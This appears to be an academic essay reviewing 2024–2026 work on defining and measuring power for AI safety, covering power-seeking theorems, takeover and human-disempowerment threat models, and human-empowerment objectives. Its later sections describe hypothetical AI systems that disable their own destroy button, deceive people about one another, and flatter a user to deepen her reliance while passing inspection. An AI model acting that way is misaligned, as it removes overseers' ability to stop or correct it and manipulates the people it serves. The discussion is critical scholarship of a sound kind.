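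There is less evidence about power than about fairness. ProPublica and Northpointe could calculate their rival figures from the same records of whom the program had flagged and whom the police had arrested. But how much power A has over B depends on what B would have done without A, which nobody records. Dahl ran into this problem with the senators. People who agree on what power means may therefore still be unable to find out who has it, and some disputes that seem to be about values may be due to missing evidence.

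Fairness fits Gallie's idea of a valued achievement much better than power does, because calling a system fair credits it with something that nearly everyone wants. It is also hard to think of a reason to measure fairness except to judge something. By contrast, an engineer may want a measure of power only to forecast whether a machine will resist being switched off, and she can check the forecast without settling any moral question. But if she wants the machine to protect people's power, she is in much the same position as a court choosing between ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's.

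## What critics of the AI measures argued and proved, 2024–2026

An engineer forecasting whether a machine will resist shutdown usually doesn't know exactly what its goals are. She can still reason that power helps with almost any goal, so the machine will probably try to gain and keep it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals may want the same means, such as survival and resources. Since 2024 several philosophers have asked what "power" would have to mean for this reasoning to work.

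### Power that is useful by definition

Some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers defining power as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs. A free ability can't make you worse off, so everybody has a reason to want power in this sense. But everybody has the same kind of reason to want free birthday candles, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to seek those. The definition also depends on the agent's ends. If we don't know what a machine wants, we can't tell what its power would consist of, and we have no grounds for thinking that its power would leave us worse off.

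If power means having more options, the claim that power is useful is substantive and sometimes false. Choosing among many options takes effort, and people with fewer may resent you. Turner and colleagues' POWER leaves out these drawbacks because it assumes an agent that finds the best plan for its goal without effort.

Gallow also separates what is worth having from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take a lot of time and might well fail. To forecast behaviour, the engineer needs to know the drawbacks and risks of seeking power as well as its benefits. The drawbacks depend on the agent's goals, which she doesn't know.

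To find out what we could predict anyway, Gallow imagines an agent with random desires. We have no reason to think it will like any outcome more than another, and knowing how much it likes one doesn't help us predict how much it likes the rest. In a one-off choice between two acts, this agent is equally likely to prefer either. But Gallow finds some biases in more complicated choices, where the agent tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires, and to choose paths that allow more choices later.

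Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a bias towards more choices differs from a preference for power. At each stage the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one of its possible plans is to take the safe option at once, and in all the others it starts by playing. If the agent is equally likely to settle on any of these plans, it will almost certainly play. A measure of power that counted possible future choices would therefore rank playing above safety, which few people would accept.

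### What people would lose

Warnings about AI usually concern people losing power to machines, and Thorstad argues that POWER is the wrong sense of power for these warnings. POWER is an ability to achieve goals in general, which is useful even to an agent that only wants to save the whales. The warnings depend on a stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad compares such a pursuit of power to robbing a bank. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but so would a world with laws and fair treatment, and someone who cares about those things won't rob a bank even if there is no chance of getting caught.

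*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment. Domination means that machines have illegitimate power over people. Legitimacy matters because a good basketball coach has power over the players without disempowering them. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a flourishing life, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops.

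One of these can happen without the others. For example, if AI systems settled the rest of the Milky Way and left Earth to us, we might all live well and run our own affairs, but we would have no say in most of what civilization did.

Bales also finds an equivocation in the argument that machines will gain power, that one party's gain in power is always another's loss, and that people will therefore lose power. Domination always has a loser, but instrumental convergence is a claim about the power to do things, which one party can gain without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may gain wealth and influence while the patients gain health and can do more than before. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they will accept anything one of them suggests. Each of them can bring about any order with certainty, so they all have complete power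 over the pizza at once.

Machines with the power to do things could still disempower people, and Bales thinks the extent depends largely on their goals. A system with long-term, very large-scale goals may seek every resource it can get, including those people need to live, while one with a modest, short-term goal would need much less. Controlling people directly would make sense mainly for machines strong enough to do so but weak enough to benefit from our labour or be threatened by our resistance.

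Measuring these losses would soon require value judgements. Measuring domination requires a view about which power is illegitimate, and measuring incapacitation requires a view about which lives flourish. Even for disenfranchisement, Bales finds it hard to separate what to call a situation from how bad it is. Some people would deny that humanity had lost power if it kept a flourishing Earth and lost only the galaxy. Bales leaves this partly open, but thinks that the worse the situation is, the more reasonable it is to call it disempowerment.

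The phrase "existential catastrophe" raises a similar problem. Thorstad notes in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, that some early definitions automatically count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as a catastrophe, while some recent ones count only bad outcomes. Under those recent definitions, proving that machines would take power from people would not prove that a catastrophe would follow.

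### The Dreamland problem

Another of Thorstad's objections applies even when we only want to predict what machines will do. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions favour entering one of two rooms over being shut down, but in their example shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself.

Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, so to people outside, the agent might as well have shut down. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and by the same theorems it now ranks above both rooms.

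The change in POWER can be large. For a very patient agent with independent, evenly spread rewards, POWER is 1/2 at shutdown, 2/3 in a room with two states to settle in, and 10/11 in a Dreamland of ten states.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then engineers have an easy way to make machines harmless. If they say instead that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states of Dreamland are all much the same, then we can't predict what agents will do from the number of states, and the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't show that they will avoid it.

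Turner answered the Pac-Man objection by saying that the number of states depends on how an agent encodes its world. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because engineers could build a machine with ten distinct ways of counting sheep. Dreamland's POWER would then depend on whether the machine's goals distinguish between them. If every goal it might have values all ten states equally, Dreamland has a POWER of 1/2, the same as ordinary shutdown. The ranking therefore depends on which goals the machine is likely to have, and the theorems were supposed to make that information unnecessary.

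Thorstad has a related doubt about shuffling rewards to see what "most" goals favour. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who likes robbing old ladies and hates helping them, but this doesn't mean that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would greatly increase the number of shuffled versions that favour crime, but it would tell us nothing more about how likely Thorstad is to commit one. Similarly, a machine's goals depend on how it learns, which the theorems don't describe.

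### Four ways to rank positions

Tarsney asks how well we could predict an agent's choices if we knew almost nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its utilities come from any probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utilities, and give complete indifference zero probability. He then defines four ways of ranking positions and asks what an agent with random goals would choose.

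| Relation | When position X ranks above position Y | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and at least one more | Is more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | Everything that Y offers lies strictly inside the range that X offers, so the agent can improve on it in every direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| Inclusion after relabelling | X passes the inclusion test once we swap the names of some outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose X |
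| Interiority after relabelling | X passes the interiority test once we swap the names of some outcomes | Is more likely to choose X |

Suppose a town has four plans for an empty site: a park, a library, a market and a car park. It puts one ticket for each plan into a hat and draws one. For an agent with no say, each plan has a 1/4 chance.

By inclusion, an agent that may withdraw the car park's ticket ranks above an agent with no say, because it can always leave the ticket in. The right is useful only if the agent likes the car park less than the average plan, which happens half the time with the same independent, evenly spread rewards as before. Otherwise, the agent doesn't care whether it has the right. If it tosses a coin in those cases, it chooses the position with the right three times out of four.

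By interiority, an agent who may withdraw any one of the tickets ranks above an agent with no say. The first agent can shift the odds toward whatever it prefers, so every agent that isn't indifferent between the plans prefers this position and would accept a small loss or a small risk to get it.

Relabelling lets us compare positions that control different things, but Tarsney shows that it weakens the prediction. In his example, one path leads to a fixed lottery over three outcomes, with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other leads to a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the names of the first two outcomes, the path with a choice offers the fixed lottery and one other. But both its lotteries shift probability from the first outcome to the second. Agents that prefer the first outcome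 take the fixed path, agents that prefer the second take the path with a choice, and the two preferences are equally likely.

These results support some familiar claims about which goals machines will pursue. A machine that survives could do nothing, with roughly the same results as if it had been destroyed, so survival ranks at least as high as destruction under inclusion. The same holds for free information, which an agent can always ignore. But Tarsney admits that inclusion and interiority are very demanding, since most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others.

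### A pair of options that the measures rank differently

The town's draw can illustrate the simplest case of this, which comes from the proof of Tarsney's main negative result. Option A lets the agent withdraw any one ticket, which leaves the other three plans with a chance of 1/3 each. Option B lets it add two tickets for any one plan, which gives that plan three of the six tickets, a chance of 1/2, and leaves the others with 1/6 each.

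Neither option ranks higher by inclusion, because neither range of chances the agent can give a plan lies inside the other. With option B the agent can raise a plan's chance above 1/3, which it can't do with option A, but it can't push a plan's chance below 1/6 and so can't rule a plan out. Relabelling the plans doesn't change this, because both options treat all four alike.

The formal measures do give each option a score. Empowerment is the maximum number of bits that the agent's move can reveal about the result. Because the plans are interchangeable, the maximum occurs when the agent is equally likely to make each of its four moves. An observer who doesn't know the move then thinks all four plans equally likely, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. In option A, the agent withdraws a ticket, which leaves three equally likely plans and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. The score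 is therefore 2 − 1.58 = 0.42 bits. In option B, the agent adds two tickets, so one plan has a probability of 1/2 and the other three have 1/6 each. The remaining uncertainty is 1/2 × log₂ 2 + 3 × 1/6 × log₂ 6, or 1.79 bits, and the score is 0.21 bits, exactly half of option A's.

POWER here is the reward an agent can expect, averaged over goals, if it uses its option as well as possible for each goal. If the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then from worst to best they average 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With option A the agent withdraws the worst plan and expects (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6. With option B it adds tickets for the best plan and also expects 0.8/2 + (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6)/6 = 0.6.

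Some recent measures of human power square the agent's best chance of achieving each goal and add up the squares. If the possible goals are the four single plans, option A gives 4 × (1/3)² = 4/9 and option B gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so option B ranks higher. If every set of plans also counts as a goal, such as "the park or the library", option A ranks higher, with a total of 8.1 against 7.4 for option B. The best chance with option A is 1/3 for a single plan, 2/3 for a pair and 1 for a set of three, while with option B it is 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

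Which option has more POWER also depends on the prior over goals. If we square each of the uniformly distributed rewards, so that most plans are fairly poor, option B has more. If we subtract each of those squares from 1, so that most plans are fairly good, option A has more.

| Measure | Option A: withdraw one ticket | Option B: add two tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
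| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| POWER, most plans fairly poor | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| POWER, most plans fairly good | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Tarsney's average of the best chance for every set of plans | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Squared chances, single plans only | 0.44 | 1 |
| Squared chances, every set of plans | 8.1 | 7.4 |

### Why no better formula would help

Tarsney proved that neither these measures nor any cleverer one can predict which option a machine will choose. Suppose one agent is happy with the library, the park or the market and objects only to the car park, so its utilities are 1, 1, 1 and 0. It prefers option A, which lets it withdraw the car park and be certain of a happy result, because option B gives it at most 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6. Another agent wants only the library, so its utilities are 1, 0, 0 and 0. It prefers option B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of a library, compared with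 1/3 under option A.

Suppose that a complete ranking puts option B above option A. For the ranking to be useful for prediction, agents with random goals must be more likely to choose option B, whatever the distribution of their goals. But the distribution might consist almost entirely of agents that are easy to please, each equally likely to object to any of the four plans, with the tiny remaining probability spread over all other goals. This distribution meets all of Tarsney's conditions, and nearly every agent drawn from it chooses option A. A ranking that puts option A above option B fails in the same way if most agents are hard to please. Ranking the options as equal also fails, because agents would then have to choose each one equally often under both distributions. The same argument works for three or more outcomes.

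In this example, an agent prefers option A exactly when the two plans in the middle of its ranking are together worth more than its best and worst plans together. Uniform rewards therefore produce a tie, because each pair's total averages 1. If an agent cares only about which plan wins, and its desires are random in Gallow's sense, it is equally likely to choose either option. Gallow has said that critics should look for the weak point in this way of assigning probabilities to desires, and asks anyone who objects to propose a better one. Tarsney's result shows that the choice of probabilities matters a great deal.

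### Missing goals and disputed values

Tarsney's proof gives a reason to use more than one measure of power, but a different reason from Gallie's or Lukes's. The reason is missing information about goals. The engineer can't rank the two options because she doesn't know whether her machine is easy or hard to please, and if she found out, she could predict its choice. Until then, she couldn't rank them even if she and her colleagues agreed about every moral question. So the proof doesn't show that power is essentially contested.

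Even good information about a machine's goals may not produce a single ranking of its options. Suppose a machine is equally likely to have any of three sets of preferences: park, then library, then market; library, then market, then park; or market, then park, then library. Given a choice between two guaranteed destinations, it would choose the park over the library, the library over the market, and the market over the park, each with probability two-thirds. An engineer who knew this could predict the more likely choice in each pair, but no single ranking matches all three predictions.

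Even if the town knew exactly what every resident wanted, people with different values could disagree about which of the two rights to give each one. Some might think it matters most to protect residents from the plans they hate, and others that it matters most to help them get the plans they love. No measurement would show either side to be wrong.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a clearer case, because it concerns one person with known goals. She gradually gets into the habit of following an AI system that only gives advice. Oberman rejects POWER here because she has one set of goals, so no prior is needed. Oberman also objects that POWER confuses control with luck. For example, if rewards in a comfortable locked room always lie between 0.8 and 1, a prisoner there has a POWER of 0.9. Someone free to choose between two ordinary places, with rewards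 between 0 and 1, has only 2/3.

Oberman measures the average score that the person being advised could still guarantee whatever the adviser said. Suppose that on her own she makes the right choice every time and scores 1 per round, and that she now follows the advice without question in 30% of rounds. If the adviser always recommends what she would have done anyway, she still scores 1. But a hostile adviser could reduce her average to 0.7, so 0.7 is all she can guarantee.

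Two people could know all of this and still disagree about whether she has lost power, which is the kind of dispute Lukes had in mind. One might say that she has, because she now depends on the adviser's good will, and the other that she hasn't, because nothing in her life has got worse. Oberman measures the worst case and calls this choice "a normative commitment". It comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree when someone else could interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does.

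### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks the lack of a complete ranking matters much less when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Because no position offers more, every agent finds absolute power at least as good as anything else, whatever its goals. Complete certainty is unlikely in practice, but Tarsney points out that small differences in what an agent can do make only small differences to its expected utility, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

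Suppose an agent in the town's draw had near-absolute power, meaning it could give any plan it liked a 97% chance and each of the others 1%. This ranks above option B by interiority, so every agent that isn't indifferent prefers it. It doesn't quite rank above option A by inclusion, because option A can rule a plan out completely. But an agent would prefer option A only if its two middle plans were almost as good as its favourite. If its worst plan is worth 0 and its best 1, the middle two would have to add up to more than about 1.97. With independent uniform rewards, this is true of about one agent in 2,000. The measures that ranked options A and B differently all rank near-absolute power well above both. It scores 1.76 bits of empowerment, a POWER of 0.79 with uniform rewards, and 3.76 on squared chances for single plans.

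Having near-absolute power is different from trying to get it, as Gallow's billion-dollar example suggests. Suppose the agent that only wants a library holds option B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting one. It could give up B to bid for near-absolute power, but if the bid fails, it will certainly not get a library. The bid is worth making if its chance of success is above 0.5/0.97, or about 52%. If the agent that only objects to the car park holds option A, it is already certain to be happy, so it has no reason to bid at any odds.

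Tarsney therefore expects the prediction to depend on the machine's circumstances. If a machine is capable enough to have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, most goals will make the attempt tempting, unless the machine can already expect a very good outcome without trying or the attempt has very serious drawbacks. If many agents keep one another in check, as people and governments mostly do today, seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. Most choices in such a world are more like the choice between options A and B, and an engineer would need to know something about the machine's goals to forecast what it will do.

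## Measures of human power that state their aims, 2025–2026

An engineer who wants a machine to protect people's power has to give it one formula, even though no formula suits every purpose. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham reworked their measure from a year earlier, which gives Ana 3 bits and Ben 1, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They aim to capture only the aspects of power that a machine, which they call the robot, could reliably work out from a model of how the world behaves.

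### From one goal to everyone's future

The calculation starts with one person and one goal, defined as a set of situations in which she would have what she wanted, such as every situation where the hospital is open. Heitzig and Potham estimate C, the chance that she would reach the goal if she had that goal, and multiply it by a factor γₕ, slightly below 1, for every step she has to wait. If γₕ is 0.99, a goal that she is certain to reach in ten steps counts as 0.90. The estimate uses a model of how people behave, so it allows for her mistakes and for what she expects others to do.

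The next step combines her goals into I, her own power:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …).

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and they favour 2. Ignoring delays, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes then scores log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can only choose which of two coins to toss, and each coin leads to a different pair of outcomes, she can reach any of four outcomes with probability 1/2 and scores log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0. With ζ at 1 she would score 1 bit in both cases. So ζ sets how much weight a few reliable options get relative to many unreliable ones.

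Allowing for mistakes also changes Ana's score when she gets her catalogue of eighty shades. Suppose she is 20 times as likely to pick the shade she wants as any other particular shade. With eight colours she gets the right one 74% of the time and scores 2.1 bits, while with eighty she gets it 20% of the time and scores only 1.7. A robot choosing the length of her catalogue to maximise her score would offer 19 shades, which gives 2.4 bits, though she would get the wrong shade almost half the time. If ζ were 3, it would offer 9 or 10, and she would be right about 70% of the time. Someone who thinks 19 is too many in effect wants a higher ζ.

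The robot then has to combine different people's power:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …).

Each person contributes a term that shrinks as her power grows, and the robot tries to keep the sum of these terms small. If ξ is 1, Ana's 3 bits contribute 1/8 and Ben's 1 bit contributes 1/2, so the sum is 5/8 and P is 0.68 bits. If Ana and Ben had 2 bits each, the sum would be 1/2 and P would be 1 bit. Moving a bit from the stronger person to the weaker one therefore raises P.

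Finally, the robot combines P over all future times and all the ways events might turn out. A bad period weighs heavily even if a good one follows. For example, with η, the parameter for unevenness over time, set to 1 and no discounting, two periods of 1 bit each score higher than a period of 0 bits followed by one of 4 bits.

### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms, conditions they think any such measure should meet. Seven concern a person's own power. Four of these require the measure to treat all goals alike, rise continuously with the chance of reaching each goal, rank two situations without regard to goals equally reachable in both, and stay the same when an unreachable goal is added. Heitzig and Potham prove that any measure meeting these four applies one function to each chance, adds the results and applies another function to the sum.

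The remaining three requirements determine the functions. First, shifting some chance from a less reachable goal to a more reachable one must increase power, so the inner function must curve upwards. Second, multiplying all of a person's chances by the same factor must not change how any two situations rank, which leaves only power functions such as C² or C³. Third, a person's power over two unrelated matters must be the sum of her power over each. For example, someone who can pick any of eight colours and separately keep a hospital open or close it can reach 8 × 2 = 16 combinations, and the logarithm turns this product into 3 + 1 bits.

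The proof's first axiom already includes the judgement that Ben's hospital counts for no more than one of Ana's colours, so the proof is less neutral than it looks. A resident who rejects that axiom has no reason to accept the formula. Felsenthal and Machover raised a similar objection to axioms for voting power.

Elsewhere the axioms do not determine a single formula. For the chance of reaching a single goal, they allow a family of formulas. Heitzig and Potham could have narrowed the family with stricter conditions, but found some hard to defend and others cumbersome, and thought it "more honest to make a pragmatic choice" of the simplest member. For power over time, the axioms allow a formula that is indifferent to unevenness, one that rewards it and one that penalizes it. Heitzig and Potham chose the third because they want the robot to keep people's power steady, and they dealt with uncertainty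 in the same way. It is reasonable to choose an objective by how a machine should behave, but someone with a different aim could choose differently without making a mistake.

They call six numbers in the finished formula normative parameters. The values below come from a small simulation in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper.

| Parameter | What it sets | Value in the 2025 simulation |
|---|---|---|
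| γₕ | How much a goal loses when a person has to wait for it | 0.99 |
| γᵣ | How much people's later power counts against their present power | 0.99 |
| ζ | How strongly reliable options count over unreliable ones | 2 |
| ξ | How strongly the robot protects the least powerful | 1 |
| η | How strongly it avoids uneven power over time | 1.1 |
| ρ | How strongly it avoids uncertainty about future power | 1, in effect |

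In the simulation, a person stood behind a locked door on a small grid, and the robot had no information about which square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This result is encouraging, but the grid held only one person, so the value of ξ had no effect on distribution between people.

The main argument for setting ζ to 2 is symmetry. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A person who can secure any of them scores 2 bits. If chance picks one whatever she does, she scores −2 bits with ζ at 2 and −4 with ζ at 3. Heitzig and Potham think that complete control by chance should score as far below zero as complete control by her scores above it. The argument is neat but not compelling, because she would score 0 if a fixed timetable decided the outcome instead, and a person with no say in either case may not feel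 that the timetable leaves her with more power.

### Protecting a person's last choice

The parameter ξ determines when the robot may sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. Suppose everybody has 1 bit, a single yes-or-no choice, and the robot could take away one person's choice to give the others more.

With ξ at 1, a person with 1 bit contributes 1/2 to the sum and a person with none contributes 1. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum starts at 1. If one of them loses her choice, she contributes 1 by herself and the other still contributes something, however powerful he becomes, so the sum rises and the robot leaves her choice alone. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum starts at 3/2. Taking one person's choice lowers it if the other two each end up with more than 2 bits, so their gains together can justify taking it.

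With ξ at 2, a person with 1 bit contributes 1/4 to the sum and a person with none contributes 1, and a lower sum is better. Four people with 1 bit each start with a sum of 1. If one of them loses her bit, she alone contributes 1, so no gain to the other three can make up for her loss. With five people, the others' gains can make up for it once they each have more than 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in general, gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 others cannot make up for such a loss.

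They admit that this aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights. It is strong in a group of a few people but weakens quickly as the group grows. In a town of 1,000 people with one yes-or-no choice each, and ξ at 1, the robot would take one resident's only choice if this gave each of the other 999 the equivalent of slightly more than 2.002 options instead of 2. The gains must be larger if the others are already powerful. If each of the 999 started with 1,024 options, the robot would have to roughly double their options.

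### How the robot would behave

Heitzig and Potham derive some behaviour that most people would want from an assistant, such as asking for confirmation before acting on a command. In their example, the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and her discount factor γₕ is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wanted is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, the chance rises to 0.96, but a second confirmation would lower it slightly because of the delay. The robot would also commit in advance to how it will respond, so that people can plan better.

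More worryingly, the robot may disable its own off switch. Suppose it has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. The robot's help gives a person extra bits of power, which she loses while it is paused. A working pause button adds 1 bit because it gives her one more yes-or-no choice. If the robot's help gives her 10 bits and she pauses it a tenth of the time, she loses as much on average as the button adds. In the paper's simulation, where she had 100 bits when the robot was running and 90 when it wasn't, the robot kept the pause button working as long as the chance of her pressing it was below about 1 in 11.

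Destruction permanently deprives her of the 10 bits. By their approximation, with γᵣ at 0.99, the robot would leave the destroy button working only if the chance of her pressing it at each step were below about one in a thousand. They conclude that for most parameter combinations the robot would disable the destroy button but not the pause button.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that this is undesirable, because the robot does it only when doing so increases human power as the formula measures it. That won't reassure anyone who doubts the formula, since the destroy button is what they would use if the formula turned out to be wrong. The formula treats the button as one more binary choice, worth no more than a choice between two colours of bench. The more valuable the robot believes its help to be, the less willing it is to be paused, so the people who depend on it most would find it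 hardest to stop.

Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might mislead people about one another. For example, if neighbours would clear the snow together only when each believed that the rest had agreed, the robot could raise everybody's power by falsely telling each of them that the others had. They suggest adding a penalty for such false beliefs.

The robot maximizes the formula only softly, partly because the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. As a precaution against Goodhart's law, it usually picks actions with high scores, but not always the highest. In the 2025 simulation, an action that scored 1 bit more than another was 32 times as likely to be chosen.

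Softness guards against small errors better than large ones. If the formula overrated an action by 5 bits, the same robot would be about 34 million times as likely to take it as an equally good action that was scored accurately. A softer robot would have less of this problem, but it would more often take actions that it correctly scores as harmful. Even with the 2025 setting, a robot choosing between two actions that differ by 1 bit would take the worse one about once in 33 times. Heitzig and Potham ask for independent experts to try to break the whole approach.

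### Oberman's conditions

Oberman has the narrower aim of finding out which safeguards limit how much power a person loses to an AI system that can only give advice. A measure must meet four conditions to be admissible for this purpose.

| Condition | What it requires | What fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-free | No assumed distribution over goals, since the person has her own | POWER |
| Steering, not luck | Power is the ability to make outcomes different, however good they already are | POWER |
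| Calibrated | The adviser has no power if its messages change nothing, and as much as an agent acting directly if she follows every message | A measure that credits the adviser with what she does unaided |
| Loss-compatible | Subtracting gives one figure for what she has lost | Empowerment, because a loss of bits doesn't tell us whether she can still get what she wants |

The measure starts with a partial order that works like Tarsney's inclusion rule, then adds a scalarization, which gives each set of futures a number. Oberman allows any scalarization that is monotone, meaning that adding futures to a set never lowers its number.

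When one set of futures contains another, no monotone measure ranks the smaller set higher. Whatever goal a person has, the best future for it in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so she can do at least as well with the larger set. An average over goals, or a sum of squares, is therefore also at least as high for the larger set. Monotone measures can contradict one another only when each set has a future that the other lacks, as with the two ways of influencing the draw over the town's empty site. So if an adviser shrinks the set of things a person can guarantee, researchers can say that the person has lost power before they agree on a measure.

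Requiring monotonicity excludes more measures than it seems to. Ana's eighty shades include her original eight, yet her score on Heitzig and Potham's formula fell from 2.1 bits to 1.7 once we allowed for mistakes. Oberman suggests Heitzig and Potham's metrics as possible replacements for the human measure in the analysis, but they are monotone only for a person who always finds the best option. The two definitions therefore also differ on whether extra options can leave someone with less power.

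### The person and the adviser

Oberman measures the person's power by what she can still secure and the adviser's by how far it could move events from the course they would otherwise take, because we worry about the two differently. The adviser's ability to wreck something counts as power just as much as its ability to improve it.

The person's power is a list of what she can guarantee for each possible goal, assuming the adviser says whatever is worst for that goal. This worst-case assumption is the "normative commitment" that Oberman takes from Pettit. The adviser's power is the largest shift it could cause in the probabilities of what she does and what happens, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0.3 over the person who follows advice without question in 30% of rounds and so can guarantee only 0.7. Oberman points out that this measure is close to Dahl's idea of getting B to do something B would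 not otherwise do. The figure does not reflect how serious the change is, so an adviser who could change what she eats for lunch and one who could stop her taking her medicine might both score 0.3.

To track losses over time, Oberman adds up the damage the adviser has already done to the person's situation and the guarantee the person has lost, then subtracts a credit for any help the adviser actually gives. If the adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway, the credit cancels the lost guarantee and the total is zero, although the person can still guarantee only 0.7. Oberman still considers the guarantee because the person could not resist if the adviser turned hostile.

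The analysis also shows how an adviser might come to have such influence. Suppose it earns approval from its user in every round, and can give up 0.1 of approval now to send a flattering message that makes her slightly more reliant. The extra reliance earns it 0.01 in each later round, and each round of delay cuts the value of a reward by 5%. The total gain is 0.097 over fourteen later rounds, less than the 0.1 given up, and 0.102 over fifteen. So the adviser's best strategy is never to flatter in a 15-round session, but to start with flattery in a 16-round session. If the relationship never ended, the adviser would flatter for 64 rounds and stop when she followed its advice about 47% of the time.

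An inspector who checked the system on its first day would find no reliance, and every later message would pass the same check. Oberman proves that a firm cap on reliance limits how much of the guarantee a user can lose, and that wiping the system's memory often enough removes the incentive to flatter. Neither step repairs harm already done or stops the user's skills from fading with disuse, which the model leaves out.

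### Comparing the two measures

Suppose a resident cares only about the town's library and can decide whether it stays open. If she makes no mistakes and we ignore delays, she has 1 bit of power by Heitzig and Potham's measure. If we score an open library as 1 and a closed one as 0, she can guarantee herself a score of 1. Now suppose a robot takes over the library, intending to keep it open, and lets her choose among eight bench colours. Her power by Heitzig and Potham's measure rises to 3 bits, but the score she can guarantee falls to 0 because the robot could change its plans and close the library.

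If she instead had both choices and lost only the benches, her count would fall from 4 bits to 1, while her guarantee for the library would stay at 1. Oberman's full definition would reflect this loss because it includes a guarantee for every possible goal, but the single figure used to track losses covers only the goal she actually has.

The two measures serve different purposes, so neither is wrong. Heitzig and Potham want an objective for a machine that may act on people for years, even though it cannot know what they want and their wants may change. Oberman wants to prove whether a safeguard protects a person with given goals. A robot that protected only what people currently want would have to find out what that was, which Heitzig and Potham think it could not do reliably. A safety inspector who used Heitzig and Potham's measure would be assuming that the robot will behave as its own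 model predicts, but the inspector needs to find out what happens if it doesn't.

Heitzig and Potham describe ways to narrow the gap. The robot could assume, when planning, that it has a small chance of breaking down or of turning into an agent that works against people's power. This should make it less likely to leave people dependent on it. It could also start out ignorant of people's goals and gradually give more weight to the ones they turn out to have. Someone would then have to choose another parameter, the speed at which it learns and forgets.

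Neither measure detects changes in what people want, which is Lukes's third dimension of power. Heitzig and Potham count all possible goals, regardless of which ones people hold, while Oberman keeps the person's goals fixed and leaves changes in them to future work. Sharma, McCain and colleagues come closer in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They wanted to find disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, but privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they defined it by outcomes rather than abilities. On their definition, an assistant disempowers someone if it distorts her view of reality or leads her to judgements or actions that are not authentically hers.

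In one example, a person who values a forest but is short of time asks an assistant to draft her comment for a public consultation. If the draft puts economic needs first and she sends it, she has acted against her own values, although she could have written it herself and her options never shrank. The definition covers this loss, which the formulas miss, but someone has to judge what is authentic, and people may disagree about whether an assistant has changed a person's mind or replaced her judgement with its own.

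### A definition in words

Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration without a formula, as a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people" in an entrenched way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Each part of the definition can be met in several ways. One company might pull far ahead of its rivals, or thieves might seize control of a powerful system. The actor might then disempower people through surveillance, or by capturing the income that used to go to workers. The result could become permanent if a ruler no longer needed the generals and officials who might once have organized a coup.

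People with very different conceptions of power could accept this definition. Those who count options, those who ask what people can guarantee and those who care about hidden influence would all agree that a dictator with automated police and total surveillance fits it. This agreement is most of what Stead and Hobbs need, since they want to give policymakers a shared language and help them compare scenarios and find places to intervene.

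Severe disempowerment is much harder to compute than to define. Suppose machines replace most workers in a country, the government pays everyone a comfortable income, and elections continue. Whether the majority is severely disempowered depends on how much the lost bargaining power matters compared with the income and the vote. An engineer could test, for example, whether more than half the population has stayed below 2 bits of power for twenty years, but she would have to defend both numbers, and people agree on the definition easily partly because it leaves such numbers out.

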